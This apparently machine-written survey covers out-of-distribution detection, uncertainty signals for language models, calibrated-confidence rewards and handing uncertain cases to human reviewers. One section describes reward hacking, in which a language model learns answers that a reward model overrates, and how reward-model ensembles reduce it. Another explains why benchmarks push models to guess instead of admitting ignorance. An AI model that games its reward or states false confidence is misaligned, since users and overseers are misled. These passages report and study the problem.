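In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection "notoriously ill-defined" because some researchers want to detect new classes and others want to detect a model's failures. Recent critics have faulted the usual detectors on both tasks.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not reward it for learning what sets other classes apart. Its logits show how uncertain it is among its own labels, and its features show whether an input is unusual in the representation it has learned. Neither gives the probability that the input came from a different source.

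The simplest example is a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance picked out the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ambiguous but familiar, and uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

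Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right measure, because unlimited familiar data would eliminate it while unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment with a Laplace approximation on the last layer, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But the argument assumes that enough familiar data would determine every weight, and images of digits with black borders would never determine the weights on the border pixels, however many images there were.

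Modelling the inputs directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow Normal(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow Normal(2, 1). Flagging inputs that have low density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging large values gives 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2, flagging large values would give 0.08. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are, which is the same difficulty Fang and colleagues found.

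*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) objects on different grounds, arguing that a monitor should reject exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. These need not be the unfamiliar ones, as the Nikon photographs showed, so the objection would apply even to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

A result from Li, Lu and colleagues illustrates this objection. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another classified over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so many of the model's answers may have been right.

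Which method ranks higher can depend on what the methods are meant to detect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared ordinary softmax confidence with GradNorm, a gradient-based score. Softmax confidence did 27.5% worse than GradNorm when every image from a familiar class counted as familiar, but 16.6% better when only correctly classified images did. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting errors.

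Defenders of OOD detection base their case on how engineers establish that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues argue that an autonomous system must recognize when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Tests within those conditions provide little evidence about its error rate elsewhere, so leaving them is a reason for caution even if its next answer is right. When an input belongs to a new class, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so detecting the new class also detects an error.

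Some of the poor results may also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still agrees with Li, Lu and colleagues that detectors without access to unfamiliar data perform worse than those with it.

The defenders' case is strongest for new classes and for conditions in which nobody has measured the error rate. The critics are right that errors are the better target for choosing which answers a person should check. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore recommends testing a system's mistakes on familiar inputs together with its handling of unfamiliar ones. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, only generative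 methods, which model the inputs themselves, protected against model failure by flagging unfamiliar recordings. Combining them with classifier scores protected against both failure modes that the benchmark examined.

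## Do the methods work for large language models?

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers, such as four referral options. A large language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are three outputs with the same meaning, so the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that the answer is right.

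A lack of data is also harder to define for language models. Anyone with the eye scanner's training set could check that it held no Heidelberg scans. Language models learn from vast text collections that developers mostly keep private, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a question is unfamiliar. A question's wording can be common even when no document contains the answer, or unusual when the answer is well documented.

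Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a definition for one kind of question, about arbitrary facts such as birthdays that follow no pattern. They use the singleton rate $s$, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. It estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the data don't contain at all. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained on $N$ such examples is at least

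$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. The theorem extends an argument from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem applies to pretraining, where a model learns to imitate text. Later training could still teach the model to answer "I don't know".

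### Four signals

**Token probabilities** are the cheapest signal. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a common uncertainty score averages their negative logarithms:

$$U = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

For an answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and $U$ is 0.34. Dividing by the length $L$ keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long.

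Pretraining makes these probabilities partly reflect what the model doesn't know. A model that has never seen a person's birthday gets a lower average loss by spreading its probability over many dates than by putting most of it on one. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

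**Semantic entropy** measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question from the same model.
2. Ask a language model whether one answer implies another, and the reverse. If both hold, put the two answers in one cluster.
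3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy of the totals. If the probabilities aren't available, use each cluster's share of the ten answers.

The table uses made-up counts and the second version of step 3:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
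| What does the drug sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" (4), "It targets KRAS G12C" (3), "KRAS G12D" (3) | 1.09 | 0.61 |

Only semantic entropy distinguishes the harmless variation in the first row from the conflict in the second.

**Stated confidence** comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. In one version, P(True), researchers show the model several of its own answers and ask whether the main one is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true".

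**Probes** are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They learn from questions with known answers to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues compared all four kinds of signal on 30 combinations of question sets and models. The average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. The models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the methods may rank differently on current models.

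### Spread among answers is not the same as ignorance

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Semantic entropy would flag these answers. But if a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as when it correctly names the capital of France every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such errors, only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

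High spread among a model's answers can also be harmless, because some prompts, such as "Name a European capital", have dozens of right answers. In an example from the paper, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both were correct, but the clustering step treated them as different answers, so the method raised a false alarm.

| Signal | What it registers | A mistake the model always repeats |
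|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Spread over the next token | Looks certain |
| Semantic entropy | Spread over meanings | Looks certain |
| Stated confidence | Whatever training has taught the model to report | May look uncertain |
| Probe | Activation patterns that accompanied errors in its training examples | May look uncertain if those examples included similar errors |

None of these signals separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble would not necessarily do so either. If five models each spread their probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, they agree perfectly, so the usual formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a single document with the right date would remove it.

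Reinforcement learning can also remove the variation among answers that sampling methods rely on. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each answer's chance of being right equals how often the model gives it. Always giving the first answer raises the average score from 0.52 to 0.60. It also lowers the semantic entropy from 0.67 to zero, even though that answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

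### Ensembles that share a base model

Ensembles of large language models usually consist of low-rank adapters added to one base model. An adapter keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Ten adapters therefore add about 4% to the number of weights. Engineers can train several adapters separately as an ensemble, or fit a Laplace approximation to the weights of a single adapter.

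All the members still share what the base model learned in pretraining. If it learned the wrong date for a treaty and the fine-tuning examples never mention that treaty, all ten adapters will probably repeat the error. An epinet has the same limitation because it works from the base model's features. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that only ensembles of full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

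Reward models provide a test of how much sharing matters. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. This training also favours answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score a bad answer 9, 8 and 3 and a good one 6, 6 and 5. The bad answer has the higher average, but the good one wins if training uses the lowest score. If all three models overrate the bad answer and score it 9, 8 and 8, it wins on both the average and the lowest score.

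Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. But even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that ensembles of low-rank adapters protected against reward hacking better than ensembles that shared everything except the output layer. Both results suggest that members should share as little as possible.

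### Why models learn to guess

A model may have a usable signal of ignorance and still answer every question, because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented facts.

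Human preferences can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn this bias.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper prints two, which doesn't match its formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. To decide when to say "I don't know", the model still has to estimate its chance of being right.

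### Rewarding calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains that estimate directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting $q = 0.3$ earns 0.09 on average, while reporting 0.9 loses 0.27. With an accurate report, the average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so finding a better answer also pays.

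*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the squared penalty works better here than a logarithmic one. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that tries to answer and accurately reports a confidence of 0.3 would score −0.31 on average. It could score zero instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. With the squared penalty, the deliberately wrong answer still scores zero, but trying to answer and reporting 0.3 scores higher, at 0.09 on average.

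Calibration learned this way can get much worse on a different kind of question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, using only the squared penalty as its reward. On factual questions like those in its training, the model's ECE was 0.157 and its AUROC for finding errors was 0.834. On school mathematics problems, the ECE rose to 0.333 and the AUROC fell to 0.669. The training labels show how often the model is right on factual questions but contain no information about its accuracy in mathematics.

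Newer versions also use the reasoning the model writes before its answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### How often the models of 2026 admit ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with $t = 0.5$. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

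Scores rose quickly in 2026. The table compares a leading model from earlier in the year with two from the benchmark's October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, publishes net scores along with accuracy or hallucination rates for the leading models, and the other figures are calculated from those. The newer edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others.

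| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older edition) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful errors are. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the penalty for $t = 0.9$, the same answers would score about −130 for Claude and roughly 20 for Gemini. Across 86 models, average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains.

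The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. A model that knows little can therefore still get a low rate by declining almost every question it can't answer. On the older edition, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Newer models don't always admit ignorance more often. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card.

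### Passing uncertain steps to a stronger model

An agent takes many steps in a row, so one bad decision can ruin the rest of a task. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap model, Qwen3-80B, for most steps and GPT-5.2 for the uncertain ones. At each step, Qwen3-80B writes out its reasoning and then chooses an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.2 redoes the step from scratch.

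The team first checked where to measure uncertainty, using 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled good or bad. Depending on the uncertainty score, the AUROC for finding bad steps was 0.68 to 0.71 for action tokens and 0.60 to 0.68 for reasoning tokens. The team then used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the agent would call GPT-5.2 about five times per task.

The table gives results for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and MiniGrid, a maze with a locked door. The uncertainty score is the average negative log-probability $U$:

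| Who takes the steps | Success, ALFWorld | Success, MiniGrid | Cost of the ALFWorld test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% | $9 |
| GPT-5.2 takes over at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% | $14 |
| GPT-5.2 takes over at uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% | $45 |

In ALFWorld, handing about 15% of the steps to a stronger model was enough to match GPT-5.2 at roughly a third of the cost. Most of the gain did not depend on which steps the stronger model took over, since choosing them at random provided 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points. The remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the margin of error. The best evidence that the uncertainty score helps is that using it to choose the steps beat random choice in every pairing of models tested.

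The uncertainty signal may also come late. In ALFWorld, the agent called GPT-5.2 mostly towards the end of a task, because the cheap model became more uncertain as it continued down a failing path. An early mistake made with low uncertainty would not have triggered a call.

### Prescribing for epilepsy in Uganda

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a Ugandan clinic's notes on a child with epilepsy and predict which drugs the doctor prescribed. Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that it followed Western prescribing habits that didn't fit local practice. Because the model's errors had this common cause, sampling it ten times could repeat the same errors.

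The team had the model learn from local cases by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. The model compared its predictions for 50 patients with the doctors' prescriptions and turned recurring mistakes into written guidance over 15 rounds, each of which produced a different set of instructions. The team kept the five sets that did best on 20 other patients and used them as an ensemble.

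Each set of instructions produces three ranked drug combinations, which are assigned probabilities of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. A combination's confidence is the weighted average of its probabilities across the five sets. If four equally weighted sets rank a combination first and the fifth ranks it second, its confidence is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.11 = 0.70$.

All the learning used the first of two patient groups, and the second came from a separate collection with different doctors and record formats. The table shows how often the top prediction matched the doctor's prescription exactly:

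| Cases the system answers | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

In the less confident half, agreement was therefore only about 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The confidence ranking still worked when the patients and clinics changed, unlike many methods in earlier sections. A conventional model trained on the first group's records was much less accurate on the second. For first visits where the doctor prescribed a single drug, that drug was among the model's top three suggestions 70% of the time in the first group and 42% in the second.

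The confidence values are harder to interpret. The formula can't give a confidence above 0.85 unless a set of instructions lists the same drugs more than once. Yet at least a third of cases in each group had a confidence of 0.90 or more, probably because the method adds repeated entries together. If so, the highest confidences reflect repetition within one list as well as agreement between the five sets.

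Agreement with the doctor also doesn't show that a prescription was the best treatment. Doctors had to choose from the drugs that were available and affordable, so the system may have learned those constraints. Rajesh and colleagues examined the trade-off between confidence and agreement on past cases, but a clinic would have to set its confidence threshold in advance. They suggest that the system could automatically handle the half of cases in which it is most confident, but also state that it isn't validated for autonomous prescribing and that a clinician should oversee every recommendation.

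## How well does an uncertainty score choose the cases to hand over?

To act on an uncertainty score, someone has to set a threshold and pass every case beyond it to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort reviews take.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

It helps to measure all costs in units of one error. If an error costs a clinic €1,000 and a review costs €50, the cost of review $c$ is 0.05. For an input $x$, let $e_M(x)$ be the model's chance of error and $e_R(x)$ the reviewer's. Keeping the case costs $e_M(x)$ on average and handing it over costs $e_R(x) + c$, so the clinic should hand it over when

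$$e_M(x) > e_R(x) + c$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no other rule has a lower average cost. Their proof is for a small model that passes cases to a larger one, but the arithmetic is the same when a person receives the cases.

Suppose the reviewer has a 5% chance of error on every case, and $c$ is 0.05. The clinic should then hand over any case where the model's chance of error is above 0.10, which for a calibrated model means a confidence below 0.90. At a confidence of 0.80, the expected loss is 0.20 if the clinic keeps the case and 0.10 if it hands the case over. At 0.95, the expected loss from keeping the case is only 0.05.

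Now suppose the clinic buys a new scanner, and answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 70% of the time. The rule keeps them all, because 0.95 is above 0.90. Among 1,000 such cases, the clinic expects 50 errors and gets 300. If the reviewer is as accurate on the new scans as on the old ones, handing them all over would have been as bad as 100 errors, with 50 from the reviewer's mistakes and the equivalent of 50 from the reviews themselves. The rule is still correct, but it uses an estimated error rate of 0.05 when the true rate is 0.30.

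A single threshold is also too simple if some errors are worse than others. Let $p$ be the model's probability of disease, and suppose that a missed disease has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1, and handing a case over has a total loss of 0.05. The expected loss is then $p$ for answering "healthy" and $0.1(1-p)$ for answering "diseased". Handing over has a lower expected loss than either answer when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.50, which includes cases that the model classifies as healthy with a confidence of 0.90.

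CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, is an early medical system of this kind. It tunes a range of confidence scores within which the diagnosis goes to a clinician, according to Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*

### When the least confident cases are the wrong ones to hand over

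A confidence threshold works best if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that it matches the best rule if ranking cases by the model's chance of error gives the same order as ranking them by the benefit of handing them over. The two orders can differ:

| Case | Model right | Reviewer right | Change in accuracy from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
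| Scan too blurred for anyone to read | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Disease outside the reviewer's specialty | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Disease the reviewer knows well | 0.85 | 0.99 | +0.14 |

If the reviewer has time for only one case, a confidence threshold selects the blurred scan, where a review achieves nothing. The reviewer should get the third case instead, although the model is most confident about it.

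The blurred scan is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and a reviewer who sees only the same scan can't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is in principle a better guide to which cases to hand over, provided the reviewer knows what the model doesn't.

### Training a model to hand over cases

In learned deferral, or learning to defer, a system learns during training which cases to hand to a person. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who wanted a rule that accounts for the person's errors as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag later added "defer" as an extra class that the model can choose like any other answer.

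Wundram and Baumgartner tested a version with the following loss, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class and $p_{\text{defer}}$ is that of the extra class:

$$-\alpha \ln p_y - (1-\alpha)\ln\bigl(p_y + p_{\text{defer}}\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary loss, and deferring does not reduce it. Lower values encourage deferring. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 and the wrong class 0.90 has a loss of 2.30. Moving 0.80 from the wrong class to "defer" reduces the loss to 1.20. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.90, the loss is 0.11, and moving 0.80 from that class to "defer" raises it to 1.20. Training therefore encourages the network to defer the kinds of image that it gets wrong.

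A clinic that uses an uncertainty score can hand over more or fewer cases by changing the threshold at any time, but with this kind of learned deferral it has to retrain the model with a different $\alpha$. The model also learns from its training examples when to defer, so it may learn a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. However, learned deferral can use records of reviewers' answers to learn which cases people handle well. The two losses in Wundram and Baumgartner's study don't use such records, so the study doesn't test this advantage.

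### Choosing glaucoma cases for review

Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The scores came from the softmax output of a single network, an ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. As each method handed over more test images, they measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for diseased and healthy eyes) on the rest. This accuracy should rise if the method hands over the right images.

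On unaltered images, balanced accuracy rose with softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network as more images were handed over. It fell steadily with Monte Carlo dropout, so choosing images at random would have worked better. Both learned methods started well but got worse, one after handing over about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. One of these methods, a two-stage method that adds a small deferral network to an ensemble, had learned the shortcut of handing over mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

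It was also hard to control how many images the methods handed over. The team trained ten versions of each learned method with different deferral costs, and small changes in the cost changed the deferral rate a lot. Many of the uncertainty scores were bunched near zero, so lowering the threshold slightly could result in handing over every image. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

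The team then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they handed over more images. Of the uncertainty scores, SWAG did best overall and Monte Carlo dropout did worst. The two-stage learned method now consistently handed over images it had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified.

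These results favour uncertainty scores over the two learned methods, but the ranking of the scores is less certain. The test set had only about 300 glaucoma images, so balanced accuracy depends on very few images once a method has handed over most of the cases. The dropout network applied dropout only right before its output layer, and applying it throughout the network might have worked better.

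A real change of camera reduced performance far more than blur or noise did. On photographs from a camera missing from the training data, all seven methods had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.61 for telling glaucoma from healthy eyes. The ensemble detected 4% of the glaucoma cases and the two-stage method detected none. The reported percentages are consistent with a collection of only 24 glaucoma cases, so the individual figures are rough, but no method was close to usable.

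Wundram and Baumgartner considered it meaningless to test deferral on these photographs. But with the costs in the first example, a clinic should have handed over all of them. The study doesn't report whether any of the scores rose enough to trigger that, which would have been useful to know.

### Training only the gate

A compromise is to keep the uncertainty estimates and train a small "gate" that decides whether to hand over. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains such a gate on held-out images to predict when an ensemble's answer is wrong. Across twelve sets of medical images, it reports an average reduction of 68.2% in the area under the risk–coverage curve (the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage).

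There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. The gate's inputs are confidence and "disagreement", but "disagreement" here is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so the gate has no information about how much the members differ. With two classes, confidence alone determines this entropy, so the gate can improve the ranking only if more confident answers are sometimes less accurate. Some of the test sets were also tiny. The results for one set of head scans are consistent with a test set of 30 images.

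A trained deferral rule can itself be wrong about unfamiliar cases. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) warn that a poorly fitted rule can put the whole workflow at risk. They apply conformal prediction to the rule so it can return a set of possible decisions instead of a single yes or no.

### When should a robot ask for help?

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured how much handing over helps. They used SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In place of a human helper, they used a stronger policy with the same architecture that had trained on demonstrations of every task. Both policies attempted each of 500 starting situations three times in a simulator, with 50 situations for each of ten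 household tasks.

The team computed uncertainty scores by applying the variance formula of a Gaussian process to the features of a trained policy. One version, or "head", uses features of the images and instruction, and another uses features from the part of the policy that produces the movements. For comparison, the team measured how much two separately trained policies disagreed.

The study rated each score on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best order in hindsight. Suppose there are four situations, and handing them over would raise their chances of success by 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 respectively. If two can be handed over, the best choice gains 1.0 in total and a random choice gains 0.5 on average. A score that picks the first and third gains 0.6, which is 20% of the way from random to best. The study combines these comparisons across every possible number of situations handed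 over.

| Order of referral | Across all tasks | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, image and instruction features | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Kernel variance, movement features | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Tasks with the fewest demonstrations first | 0.52 | – |
| Benefit observed in one attempt, tested on the other two | – | 0.27 |

The kernel-variance heads matched the two-policy ensemble, and the faster one scored all 500 situations in 0.8 minutes of computing instead of 38.8. But counting how many demonstrations the policy had seen of each task did just as well. The first column averages an early and a later stage of training. At the early stage, the weaker policy had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and almost always failed them, so a method could choose well just by separating those tasks from the other three. An uncertainty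 score is still useful for new tasks, for which nobody has a count.

Within a task, none of the scores was good at identifying which cases to hand over, partly because of luck. At the later stage, about 44% of the variation in success was between repeated attempts at the same situation, which no score computed beforehand could predict. Even the benefit observed in one attempt was a poor predictor of the benefit in the other two.

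The scores did much better in a second experiment, where the team altered the images or instructions. Within each task, the head on movement features scored 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the ensemble. The conditions were favourable because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the weaker policy in none. With heavily reworded instructions, the stronger policy succeeded in 58% and the weaker in 13%.

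Unfamiliarity alone isn't a good reason to hand over, as other alterations show. Image noise did no noticeable harm, so there was nothing to gain from help. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally. When something blocked the camera's view of the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the weaker one.

### Scores for the errors that cost most

A general uncertainty score doesn't distinguish doubt between two harmless answers from doubt about a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide epistemic uncertainty among the classes. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, which varies between networks sampled from the posterior, and $\bar{p}_k$ is its average, the score for that class is

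$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar{p}_k}$$

Each class's score is the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice its average probability. The scores add up to approximately the mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement. Dividing by the average matters for rare classes, because a probability that is usually close to zero can't vary much. At a variance of 0.0016, a class scores 0.0016 if its average probability is 0.50 and 0.013 if its average is 0.06.

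Toure and Stephens compared uncertainty scores on photographs of diabetic retinopathy, treating the severe grades as the ones a clinic must not miss. Using a Bayesian neural network, they handed over the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty and measured the share of the remaining severe cases that the network had classified as safe. The share was 43.9% with ordinary confidence, 33.9% with mutual information and 30.2% with the higher $C_k$ of the two severe grades, all of which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

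The best score also depended on how the team approximated the posterior. The table gives the same miss rate combined over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The third score, called CBEC, looks for probability that shifts between a safe grade and a severe one from sample to sample:

| Score | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Higher $C_k$ of the severe grades | 0.285 | 0.419 |
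| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.197 |

A clinic would therefore have to test the score and the network together. CBEC also did better than $C_k$ with an ensemble of five networks, scoring 0.223 compared with 0.390.

### Checking whether a threshold helps

Raising a confidence threshold should make the remaining answers more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for this. For any two confidence levels $a < b$, answers with confidence between $a$ and $b$ must be no more accurate on average than answers at or above $b$. This follows because accuracy above $a$ is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies, so removing the lower-confidence group lowers accuracy only if that group was more accurate.

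Suppose answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 are right 85% of the time, answers above 0.8 are right 75% of the time, and both groups are the same size. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 then lowers the accuracy of the answers the model keeps from 80% to 75%. Checking for this problem takes only a set of labelled cases. But passing the check doesn't show that the reviewer would do better than the model on the cases handed over.

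Doku tested this with a system that predicts film ratings and measures its confidence by the number of past ratings. For new users, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system withheld the least certain 25% of its predictions. When the system instead learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, withholding more predictions first lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021 and then raised it to 1.035. A long history of ratings doesn't show whether someone's taste has changed since.

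Updating the thresholds with recent ratings didn't help. When the system withheld 15% of its predictions, the average error was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with the original ones. The score ranked the predictions poorly, and a new threshold doesn't change the ranking. Disagreement among five models was a better score, and using it lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001. These differences are small, and the evidence that thresholds fail as data change comes mainly from this one dataset.

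### Switching rules when the data change

Learned deferral relies on estimates of the model's accuracy and the reviewer's, and either estimate can be wrong on unfamiliar data. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in the published version of Pearson's work, therefore argue that a system should use its epistemic uncertainty to choose between deferral rules. The research comes from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

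Pearson describes two methods. The first estimates how common a record's features are among past frauds and among past legitimate applications, and sends the record to a person if it is unusual for both. Otherwise, the second method, learned deferral, decides who handles it.

The second method gradually moves the estimate of a reviewer's accuracy towards that reviewer's past average as records become less familiar. Suppose learned deferral predicts that a reviewer will be right with probability 0.95, but the reviewer's average is 0.80 and the record's familiarity score is 0.1. The method gives the prediction a weight of 0.1 and the average a weight of 0.9, then combines them on the logit scale to get an estimate of 0.82.

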